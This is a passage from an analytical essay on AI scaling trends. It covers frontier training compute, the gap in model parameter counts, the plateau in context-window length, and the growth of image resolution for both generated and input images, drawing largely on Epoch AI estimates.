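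The catch-up is also specific to one generation of language models. GNMT, which processed language too, held the training compute record in 2016. Epoch AI's analysis begins in June 2017 with the transformer, which Google first trained with 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 900 times less than GNMT. So when a new method starts small, its first few years of growth may reflect the amount of hardware other projects already use more than the method's own limits.

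### The parameter gap

Growth in parameter counts sped up at about the same time as growth in frontier compute slowed. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied 238 notable models and found that model size doubled about every 40 months until 2018 and every 4 months from 2018 to 2022. They attribute the difference in timing between the two trends to language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. As developers turned to language, parameter counts could grow rapidly without a matching rise in compute.

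A single line describes that surge poorly because it makes one large jump look like very fast, steady growth. From 2020, many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few fell in between. Villalobos and colleagues found that model size doubled every 8 months below this gap, but they found no trend above it. Over four years, the single line's doubling every 4 months gives growth of about 4,000 times, while doubling every 8 months gives 64 times.

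To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they simulated models scattered randomly around one exponential trend and recorded the widest gap in each simulation. They estimated the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000. That estimate is uncertain because they ran only 10,000 simulations and so must have extrapolated. Among language models alone, where most of the gap lies, the chance was about 1 in 50. They also tested the gap after someone had noticed it, which makes an unusual result more likely.

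Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations. The first is a technical threshold. During training, one chip of that period could hold a model of only 1 or 2 billion parameters, and a single machine with 8 or 16 chips could hold about 20 billion. A larger model had to be split between machines, which took a lot of new engineering. Once a team had done that work, it had little reason to stop at 30 billion. The threshold is well documented, but the developers Villalobos and colleagues asked didn't describe it as a major factor. One group, EleutherAI, gave a related reason for stopping at 20 billion: a model of that size still fits on one chip in use.

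The other explanation starts with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model. To beat it at writing English, a team had to build a model of similar size or find a better method, and teams that couldn't afford that worked on other problems, such as Arabic or Japanese text. Most models on either side of the gap fit this pattern. Villalobos and colleagues considered this explanation better supported, but noted that no gap followed a similar jump in 2013 with the word-representation model Word2Vec.

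The two explanations are compatible, and both describe a step followed by a pause. The gap spanned a factor of ten when GPT-3 came out, but by 2022 new models at both edges had already narrowed it to a factor of 3.5.

### When the best model is no longer the largest

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, the training compute of the five largest language models at any time has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its successor, Grok 4, has the largest published estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, the same rate that Epoch AI had found for the largest models after 2018.

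The Grok 4 figure is less certain than most. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3's training, assumed how much xAI had scaled it up, and estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost $490 million.

If OpenAI had kept to its pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers improve a model with methods such as reinforcement learning.

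Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

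OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on a large model are slow and expensive and Anthropic's models were ahead at programming. OpenAI also needed more high-quality post-training data than it had. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

As a result, the largest models were no longer necessarily the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while growth of 5 times a year would have meant 56 times. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller competitors. Over this period, training compute kept growing exponentially for the largest models but nearly plateaued for the best ones.

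Epoch AI expected the plateau to be temporary because post-training compute can grow much faster than the total only while it is a small part of it. This resembles the catch-up of language models. Suppose post-training starts at 1% of the pretraining budget and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites. After four months, it has raised the total by less than a tenth. After eight months, it equals pretraining and the total has doubled. After a year, it would be ten times pretraining. Once post-training is a large part of the total, either it slows down or the whole budget has to grow with it. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

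The final training run also accounts for a smaller share of a developer's effort than it used to. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the small model's total.

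### The missing estimates for 2026

Published compute estimates for 2026 models are hard to find. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then 14 months old, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold each year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that September. Public figures are not enough to tell whether growth continued at that rate or stopped with Grok 4, or whether the forecast for GPT-6 was right.

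The hardware for a larger run probably existed. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that monthly capacity by the end of 2026. At 40 runs a month, each of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a data centre devoted to one model would reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. But companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, and they don't have to use the whole capacity for a single model.

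Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year doesn't show whether growth has recently stopped. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year for five years and then not at all for a sixth. A straight line fitted on a log scale to evenly spaced data from all six years would give growth of 4.4 times a year, which is within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6.

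## Growth in context length

Developers publish context length to tell customers how much text they can send, so researchers rarely have to estimate it, unlike training compute. The data include exact values up to the newest models. The growth rate of context length also changes more sharply than that of training compute or measured ability.

The context limit of OpenAI's early models doubled with each generation, as the blogger Matt Rickard's list in *The Context Length Observation* shows. GPT-4 then raised it eightfold. In May 2023, Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, when ChatGPT still took about 4,000, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). OpenAI reached 128,000 that November, and Anthropic reached 200,000 within weeks, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023). The first million-token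 model, Google's Gemini 1.5, followed in February 2024, according to Willison's collection *20 posts tagged “long-context”*.

| Date | Model | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 4,096 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,768 |
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
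| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, limited preview | 1,000,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | about 1,000,000 |

In November 2026, all four current models in Anthropic's *Models overview* accepted 1 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can fill 922,000. AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of browser extensions, lists 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 models. The three companies' limits are within 5% of one another.

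| Stretch | Total growth | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to November 2022 | 8× | 1.6× |
| November 2022 to February 2024 | 244× | about 95× |
| February 2024 to November 2026, leading developers' usual offer | 1.0× | 1.0× |

The middle rate depends slightly on what counts as a release, because only selected customers could use a million tokens in February 2024. Epoch AI dates the 2-million-token version to May, which would make the rate a factor of about 65 a year. From GPT-1 to OpenAI's 128,000 tokens in November 2023, context length grew by an average factor of 2.8 a year. That average hides the change in rate, since it is far above the rate before ChatGPT and far below the rate after it.

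### The estimate of thirtyfold growth a year

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. It collected the context windows of 123 models, kept those among the ten longest at release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of length against release date. The line explained 76% of the variation, and the 90% interval for the yearly growth factor ran from 10 to 50.

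From 1 million tokens in February 2024, that rate gives the following length by December 2026, 2.8 years later:

1,000,000 × 30^2.8 ≈ 14 billion tokens

Even tenfold growth a year, the bottom of the interval, would give a context window of 630 million tokens. The windows usually offered in late 2026 are about 600 times smaller. Epoch AI's estimate described past growth and wasn't a forecast for 2026, but a later Epoch AI essay suggested that windows long enough to hold months of work could arrive soon if growth continued at even a fraction of that pace.

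The record context length had nearly stopped rising before the estimate came out. After Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 2 million tokens in May 2024, only one model in Epoch AI's list, Llama 4 Scout, had exceeded that length by June 2025. As with training compute, a line fitted to the whole period can hide a recent stop in growth.

The rule for choosing models, which kept those with one of the ten longest context windows at release, also steepened the line. The first eleven models all qualified because there were so few to compare them with. They included versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that accepted only 4,000 tokens, when Claude already accepted 100,000. By spring 2025, even a million tokens was not enough to qualify. The line therefore partly measures how fast other models caught up with the longest one. Without Scout, the longest window in the same list grew by a factor of 4.8 a year from Claude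 2 (July 2023) to June 2025. With Scout, it grew by a factor of 14 a year from Claude 2 to April 2025.

Other companies continued to catch up, but the record context length did not increase. OpenAI's longest window grew from 128,000 tokens in November 2023 to 1,047,576 in April 2025, a factor of 4.3 per year. Anthropic's grew from 200,000 in November 2023 to 1 million in August 2025, a factor of 2.5 per year. Neither company passed Google's 2024 maximum.

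Llama 4 Scout is unusual, but it should be included because Meta released it for anyone to download and its claimed window of 10 million tokens was a real design decision. Even with Scout included, growth falls short of the trend of 30 times a year. The increase from Gemini 1.5's 1 million tokens to Scout's 10 million was 7.6 times a year, while the trend would have reached 48 million by the same date. In Epoch AI's tests, Scout's accuracy fell to 80% at inputs of only 464 tokens. The very long window may not be the cause, since the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, which has a window a tenth as long, fell to 80% at 474 tokens.

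### Why long inputs are hard to process

In a step called attention, a transformer relates each token to all the tokens before it, which makes about n²/2 pairs for a text of n tokens. Going from ChatGPT's 4,096 tokens to a million multiplies the tokens by 244 and the pairs by about 60,000. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to n, so attention is a small part of the total for short texts and most of it for very long ones.

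Memory is a separate limit. For every token it has read, a model stores two sets of numbers in each layer, known as keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. They take up

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where heads are the parallel units of attention that keep their own keys and values. With 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, each token needs about 0.33 megabytes. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 1.3 gigabytes, and a million tokens need 328, more than four graphics chips of 80 gigabytes can hold. That is for one user's text, before counting the model itself. The requirements for a small open model are similar in scale. Alibaba's Qwen team recommended at least 120 gigabytes to run a 7-billion-parameter model on a million tokens, as Willison reports, although the parameters alone fill only about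 15.

Researchers eased these limits in several ways. FlashAttention, which a Stanford group published in May 2022, addressed another memory problem. Ordinary software stored a score for every pair of tokens, which took about 2 gigabytes per head in each layer for a 32,768-token text. FlashAttention works through the scores in small blocks and never stores the full table, so the memory for this step grows in proportion to length. Rickard writes that it also made computation proportional to length, but FlashAttention still computes a score for every pair.

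Position encodings needed a different remedy. A model learns word order from numbers that mark each token's position, and if it has trained only on positions up to 4,096, it handles position 10,000 badly. Position interpolation, published in June 2023, rescales the numbers:

new position = old position × (old limit / new limit)

Position interpolation can extend a model's context limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens by dividing every position by eight, so that the last token is still numbered 4,096. Some further training then adapts the model to the closer spacing. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) used a later variant, YaRN, to run Qwen models at 131,072 tokens instead of 32,768.

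Engineers can also split one text among many chips. In Ring Attention, from October 2023, each chip holds one segment and passes its keys and values around a ring, so that every chip can compute attention between its segment and all earlier ones. The maximum context length grows with the number of chips, but the method doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Whether the methods arrived at the right time

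FlashAttention is the strongest candidate for what started the period of fast growth. It came out ten months before GPT-4's 32,768-token context window, which left enough time for OpenAI to use it. But OpenAI hasn't explained how it extended the window, so the timing shows only that FlashAttention could have been the cause.

Anthropic announced a 100,000-token context window a month before the paper on position interpolation appeared, so the paper can't have prompted that jump, though Anthropic may have found something similar on its own. Ring Attention appeared four months before Gemini 1.5, which left very little time to work a new method into a model of that size, and Google may well have had its own way of splitting text among chips.

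The published methods better explain the models that followed. Code Llama, which Meta derived from Llama 2, raised the context limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens through further training on longer texts. But when it came out in August 2023, Claude already accepted six times as many tokens.

A change in demand may have mattered as much as any method. Rickard notes that most documents in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used for training, have fewer than 2,000 tokens. A longer window was of little use in a model that mainly learned to continue web pages. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people wanted to give models contracts, books and whole programs, and GPT-4's longer window came less than four months later. This would explain why context lengths doubled slowly for years and then rose quickly. Developers may have been able to increase them further before they tried, as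 with training compute in the early 2010s.

Attention methods have continued to become more efficient since 2024, but context length has not jumped again. Epoch AI describes two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, that replace three out of every four full-attention layers with layers whose computation grows in proportion to context length. This cuts the number of token pairs to a quarter. Other models use sparse attention, in which each token looks at only a selection of earlier ones. If more efficient attention were enough to start a new S-curve, the context length that models typically offer should have risen by now.

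### What cost can explain

Google had already tested a context length of 10 million tokens when it announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, but it decided not to release that version because of the expense, according to Epoch AI. The next month, Anthropic said all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it sold them with a limit of 200,000. Both companies could have offered longer contexts than they did, so technical limits alone can't explain the plateau.

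The cost of attention still shows in the newest models. In 2026 Epoch AI sent texts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, asked for a one-word answer, and timed how long the first word took. It fitted this formula, with x in millions of tokens:

time = α + βx + γx²

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the squared term was large and clearly different from zero. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was indistinguishable from zero, and a straight line fitted just as well. Claude Opus 5 also looked close to straight, but its timings were too noisy to tell. At a million tokens, the fitted curves give waits of 23 seconds for Sol and 13 seconds for Sonnet. Extended far beyond anything Epoch AI measured, they would give 19 minutes for Sol and about 2 minutes for Sonnet at 10 million tokens, and 65 years for Sol at the 14 billion tokens implied by the old trend.

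Such waits are a strong reason for OpenAI not to offer 10 million tokens with its present design, but they don't explain why Anthropic stopped at the same limit. If the square law were the main constraint on every company, Anthropic, which seems to have avoided it, should offer a longer context than the others. Anthropic even ended its surcharge on long inputs in March 2026 (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*), so that a 900,000-token request costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one, but it did not raise the limit.

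A constant price per token can still discourage long contexts, particularly for agents, which work through a task in many steps and reread the conversation at each one. In Epoch AI's example, a single step with Opus 5 costs about $0.08 when the stored conversation has 100,000 tokens and would cost $0.48 with 900,000, even at the reduced price for text the model has already processed. Over 200 steps, the difference is about $80. OpenAI's price per token rises for longer requests. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an input price of $10 per million tokens for requests up to 272,000 tokens and $20 above that, so a request with the maximum input costs about $18, excluding output.

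### Whether people want longer windows

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rarely uses the full window that OpenAI sells. By default, it compacts the conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens, replacing older material with a summary. Senior OpenAI employees have publicly advised against raising that limit. At 272,000 tokens, the squared term accounts for only about a sixth of Sol's wait, so limiting that term can't be the main reason for the default. The doubled price begins at the same length, and OpenAI has also described keeping unneeded text out of the conversation as a goal in itself.

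Similarly, Google's Antigravity Agent compacts its context at about 135,000 tokens, an eighth of the advertised window, and the September 2026 version kept that threshold. Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, gives its newest models the full million-token window by default.

Compaction lets an agent work for days without a longer window, which lowers the demand for one, but it also loses information. In the forum thread *Frustrated with aggressive context compaction before plan execution*, one customer found from his session logs that Google's tool compacted after roughly 220,000 to 260,000 tokens. Others complained that it lost decisions that an earlier tool had retained. These users want more context than they get, but they are mostly asking for the million tokens Google already advertises.

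Much longer windows would have uses if they were cheap. Epoch AI calculates that a million tokens hold only half an hour of screen recording at two images a second. Ten million would hold nearly six hours, and 10 billion about eight months, perhaps enough for a model to learn a job by rereading its own experience. Demand therefore seems weak largely because of present prices, and cost is the better-supported explanation for the plateau.

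### Advertised and usable length

The remaining possible explanation is that models use distant text poorly, so users gain little from sending more. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. In July 2025, Chroma tested 18 models by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, although the question stayed the same. It fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence, and adding even one similar but wrong sentence lowered it further. Chroma benefits from doubts about long inputs because it works on retrieval, which selects passages so that the model needn't read everything. But its experiments isolate the effect of length well, and it published the code.

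In a 2025 study, Epoch AI measured usable length more directly with two tests. One tested whether a model could follow a story, and the other whether it could find the right passage in a conversation that also contained a similar one. For each model, Epoch AI fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and used it to find the length at which accuracy dropped to 80%.

| Model | Released | Advertised length | Length at 80% accuracy |
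|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

Between the first and last of these models, Google's advertised length halved while its usable length grew 128-fold. Epoch AI's summary reports growth of more than 250-fold in nine months, which is closer to its fitted line than to the records. A graph of advertised lengths would show a plateau over these months, even though usable length had some of the fastest growth in AI.

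The size of that growth is very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the yearly rate runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released about two weeks apart scored 122,500 and 13,600 tokens, so a difference of a few times between models may mean little. The story test also stopped at 192,000 tokens, so the figure of 877,000 is partly extrapolated. Still, a 128-fold rise is unlikely to be only noise, because OpenAI's models improved greatly over the same months.

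This also weakens the explanation that context length plateaued because models used long contexts poorly. If developers had been waiting for models to make good use of a million tokens, Google should have had reason to go further after June 2025. It had advertised 2 million tokens as coming soon for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as FutureSearch notes in *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026), but the limit stayed at 1 million. The argument would be stronger if the tests were harder, because when the conversation contained seven similar passages instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting.

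## Growth in image resolution

Developers publish image resolution as they do context length, but there seems to be no standard study of how it has grown. *Is One GPU Enough?* (2024) comes closest, with a paragraph on how Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, went from 512 pixels a side to 768 and then 1,024. The dates and sizes in the two tables below therefore come from individual research papers and product pages. One table covers the images models generate, and the other covers the images they take in.

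In both cases, the computation required depends on the total number of pixels. An image 4,096 pixels on each side has 16 times as many pixels as one with 1,024 on each side. If a transformer treated every pixel as a token, its attention step would compare 256 times as many pairs of pixels.

### Images that models generate

The table leaves out tools that enlarge or redraw an existing picture.

| Date | System | Subjects | Pixels a side | Total pixels |
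|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First GANs | Digits, faces, small photographs | 28 to 48 | up to 2,304 |
| November 2015 | DCGAN | Mainly bedrooms and faces | 64 | 4,096 |
| December 2016 | StackGAN | Mainly birds and flowers, from captions | 256 | 65,536 |
| October 2017 | Progressive GAN | Mainly celebrity faces | 1,024 | 1.05 million |
| February 2021 | DALL-E | Almost anything, from captions | 256 | 65,536 |
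| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Almost anything, from captions | 1,024 | 1.05 million |
| October 2024 | Sana (research model) | Almost anything, from captions | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| September 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | Almost anything, from captions | about 4,000 | about 16 million |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Almost anything, from captions | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | Almost anything, from captions | 3,840 × 2,160 | 8.3 million |

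From 2014 to 2017 the pixel count grew 455-fold, or by a factor of about 6.3 a year. No system in the table exceeded 1,024 pixels a side until 2024, so growth from 2017 to 2024 averaged only a factor of 1.5 a year. The average for the whole decade, a factor of 2.4 a year, understates growth in the first period and overstates it in the second.

The systems up to 2017 were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which developers train two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), the fakes ideally become so good that the discriminator's estimate is close to 0.5 for every image.

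The first GANs produced tiny images because they were trained on tiny images, which had no finer detail for them to learn from. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) reports experiments on handwritten digits (28 pixels a side), colour photographs (32) and faces (48). DCGAN then introduced convolutional layers, which process neighbouring pixels together. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) credits these layers with making GANs far more effective, but DCGAN's images were still only 64 pixels a side. StackGAN reached 256 pixels by using two GANs, one that generated a 64-pixel image from a caption and one that enlarged it and added detail.

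By 2017, unstable training was the obstacle to higher resolution. More detail makes generated images easier to tell from real ones, and once the discriminator is nearly always right, the generator gets little useful feedback. In November 2017, *High-resolution Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* still described images of 256 or 512 pixels as very hard to generate.

*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) had passed that barrier a month earlier. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), the team started with images of 4 × 4 pixels and added layers for finer detail as the images grew. The width doubled eight times, from 4 pixels to 1,024. The networks learned the overall shape of a face before they had to produce hair or skin, which made training faster and more stable. Here a new method came first,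 and it reduced the need for hardware. It also needed better data, so the team built a higher-quality version of a collection of celebrity photographs.

### A new method with fewer pixels

OpenAI's first DALL-E came out more than three years after Progressive GAN, but its images had one sixteenth as many pixels. DALL-E was a transformer that predicted an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the paper that introduced it, explains that using raw pixels as tokens would take far too much memory at high resolution.

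OpenAI therefore trained a separate network to compress each 256 × 256 image into a grid of 32 × 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. With up to 256 tokens for the caption, the whole sequence had at most 1,280 tokens, within GPT-3's limit of 2,048. At the same rate of compression, a 1,024 × 1,024 image would have needed 16,384 tokens, eight times that limit. Even at 256 × 256, OpenAI restricted attention to save computation. According to *RenAIssance* (2023), each layer related an image token only to others in its row, its column or a nearby block.

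DALL-E produced images with fewer pixels than some earlier models, but it was more general. zentralwerkstatt's *Ten Years of Image Synthesis* notes that researchers judged the GANs of the late 2010s mainly on aligned faces, and that GANs had limited success with more varied pictures. In aligned photographs the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place, which makes the task much easier. DALL-E trained on 250 million captioned images from the internet, according to *Food-500 Cap* (2023), and could draw plausible pictures of very different subjects. StackGAN had already made 256-pixel images from captions in 2016, so DALL-E was no advance in pixel count.

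Transformers had started at even lower resolutions. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) includes image models that worked at 32×32 pixels, about a thousandth of Progressive GAN's pixel count.

This complicates the chain view, because a chain of methods need not rise smoothly on any one measure. People adopt a new method when it is better at something they want, which the chosen measure may not capture. Record resolution plateaued from 2017 to 2024, while the resolution of the most capable general systems started at 256 pixels in 2021 and climbed steeply. Dating the new curve from the next resolution record would put its start in 2024, more than three years late.

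If pixel-by-pixel drawing ever replaced today's image generators, resolution would probably fall again at first, though nothing yet suggests that it will replace them. *PixelBench* (2026) tested chatbots that draw by specifying each pixel, on grids from 16 to 128 pixels a side, and many did worse at 64 than at 32. GPT-6 Astra kept the subject and composition recognizable as the grid grew, but other models sometimes left out the subject or filled the picture with repeated patterns. Specialized models that predict single pixels also still work with small images. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) used 32 × 32 images for most of its experiments to keep the computation manageable, and went no higher than 64 × 64.

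### From 256 pixels to 4K

Text-to-image systems returned to 1,024 pixels in 2022 with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. A diffusion model needs tens to hundreds of passes through the network to make an image, compared with one for a GAN, so running every pass at full resolution takes a lot of compute.

DALL-E 2 avoided most of that computation with super-resolution stages. One diffusion model produced a 64×64 image, a second enlarged it to 256×256, and a third enlarged it to 1,024×1,024. The first stage, which determined the composition, produced only 1/256 as many pixels as the final image. But each extra model needs its own training, as *Is One GPU Enough?* points out.

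Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, works on a compressed version of the image in what is called a latent space. It represents an image of 512 × 512 pixels as a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 16,384 numbers instead of the 786,432 in the full image. The diffusion model removes noise from this grid, then a decoder turns the result into pixels.

*Make-A-Scene* (2022) traces the development of this compression from a method called VQ-VAE through DALL-E's compressor to VQGAN, which produced sharper reconstructions partly by adding a discriminator like the one in a GAN. Later methods therefore kept part of the GAN approach, so a chart of separate S-curves would overstate how cleanly the GAN curve ended.

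The new use came before the methods that brought resolution back to 1,024 pixels. In 2021, DALL-E had shown that a model could draw almost anything from a caption, which gave developers a reason to make such images larger. More computing power surely helped, but both methods worked by reducing the computation needed per image.

Stronger compression also helped make 4K images (about 4,000 pixels across) possible. Sana shrank each side 32-fold instead of the usual 8-fold, so a 4,096-pixel image became a 128 × 128 grid, the same size previously needed for a 1,024-pixel image. *Seedream 4.0* (2025), ByteDance's paper on its image generator, likewise credits a compressor that greatly reduces the number of image tokens.

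The token counts in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* fit this explanation. A square image from Nano Banana 2 takes 1,120 tokens at 1,024 pixels a side and 2,520 at 4,096, so 16 times the pixels take only 2.25 times the tokens. These counts may reflect how Google sets prices more than how much computation the model does.

Sana reached 4,096 pixels about a year before the commercial products in the table, so the method again came before wide use. Google released its first Nano Banana model, limited to about 1,024 pixels, in August 2025 and the 4K Pro version that November, according to Telepolis.pl's *Google odpala nowy generator obrazów 4K. Zobacz, czy już to masz*. OpenAI followed in April 2026.

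### Images that models take in

Input resolution barely changed during the years when GANs improved fastest.

| Date | System | Largest image processed | Total pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 224 × 224 | 50,176 |
| January 2021 | CLIP, best version | 336 × 336 | 112,896 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo with vision | 768 × 2,048, in tiles | 1.6 million |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 1,568 on the long edge | about 1.2 million |
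| 2026 | Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 on the long edge | about 3.8 million |
| mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | 30,000 patches | about 31 million |

From AlexNet to CLIP, the pixel count grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Some classifiers used larger images, and EfficientNet-B7 used 600 pixels a side in 2019, but 224 pixels a side remained the usual size. In the five and a half years after CLIP, the count grew about 270-fold, or by a factor of 2.8 a year.

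Technical limits probably didn't cause the long plateau. By 2017, GANs were producing images with 20 times as many pixels, and object detectors routinely took in larger pictures. A classifier's standard task was to name the main object in a photograph, and 224 pixels are usually enough for that. A fixed size also made classifiers easier to compare.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, still used images roughly 224 pixels on a side. Developers then used encoders like it to feed images to language models, and people wanted those models to read documents. On an A4 page scaled to 224 pixels tall, a line of 10-point type is less than 3 pixels high, which is too small to read.

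Cutting the image into tiles solved this without a new kind of encoder. Cohere's *image inputs* describes a system that shrinks a large image to fit within 1,536 × 2,048 pixels, cuts it into tiles 512 pixels square, and adds a small preview of the whole picture. The tiles and the preview take 256 tokens each. An image of 10,000 × 20,000 pixels shrinks to 1,024 × 2,048, which makes eight tiles and a preview, or 2,304 tokens. The encoder never processes more than 512 pixels a side, and the preview shows how the tiles fit together. In this example, though, shrinking the image leaves only about 1% of its original pixels.

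Tiling is simple enough that developers could have used it years earlier, so for input images, the new use came before the method.

Anthropic's more recent increase also followed a new use. Its limit on an image's long edge was 1,568 pixels in April 2024 and had not changed by October 2025. Anthropic's *Vision* now gives a limit of 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models, and says the extra detail is for dense documents, screenshots and computer use, in which the model operates a computer by looking at its screen. Letters 20 pixels tall on a 4K screen shrink to under 8 pixels at the old limit and about 13 at the new one.

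OpenAI's limit is much higher. Its *Image input token and cost calculator* lists a maximum of 30,000 patches, and its example implies that each patch is 32 pixels a side, so a square image about 5,500 pixels a side would just fit. At "high", a lower setting, GPT-5.6 reduces a square image 6,000 pixels a side to 2,500 patches, or 1,600 pixels a side.

Longer context windows made these image sizes practical. One image at Anthropic's new limit takes up to 4,784 tokens, more than ChatGPT's entire context window in 2022. If each of OpenAI's patches takes about one token, 30,000 patches would nearly have filled the original GPT-4's longest window. Growth in one series can therefore remove a limit on another, so it is risky to forecast each separately.

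### When the resolution is already enough

Whether more input resolution helps depends on the task. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* reports that full detail can significantly improve results on handwriting, dense tables and small labels. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* compared low and automatic detail on 1,730 visual questions and found that low detail made models without reasoning less accurate on text-heavy images. Anthropic advises customers to shrink images first if they don't need the detail. So Anthropic's plateau at 1,568 pixels can't have meant that that resolution was enough for every use.

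Price is a weak explanation for keeping the limit low. A 4K image sent to Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 2 cents, though the cost would add up for an agent that takes hundreds of screenshots.

The evidence on generated images is mixed. *Is One GPU Enough?* takes their rising sizes as a sign of demand for higher resolution. But Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* lists 1K as the default size for Nano Banana 2, even though the model can produce 4K. This suggests that about a million pixels is enough for most requests. OpenAI's announcement of its November 2026 upgrade, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), emphasized faster generation, animated GIFs and more precise editing.

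Technical limits haven't disappeared either. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* still calls outputs above 2,560 × 1,440 pixels experimental. But Microsoft lists the maximum for GPT Image 2 as 8,294,400 pixels, exactly the number on a 4K screen. OpenAI seems to have chosen that maximum to match 4K screens, since a limit set by memory or computing time would be unlikely to match them exactly.

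If 4K is enough for most buyers, cheaper computation alone won't start another rise in output resolution. A new use might start one. The resolution of input images stayed near 224 pixels per side for years, until the need to read documents pushed it up.

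## Spending and hardware as triggers of new phases

A surge in spending or a better chip could start a new growth phase, because a record training run soon needs a cluster that nobody has yet built or paid for. Image resolution is easier to raise than training compute. Once customers wanted AI to read documents, developers could raise it on hardware they already had.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

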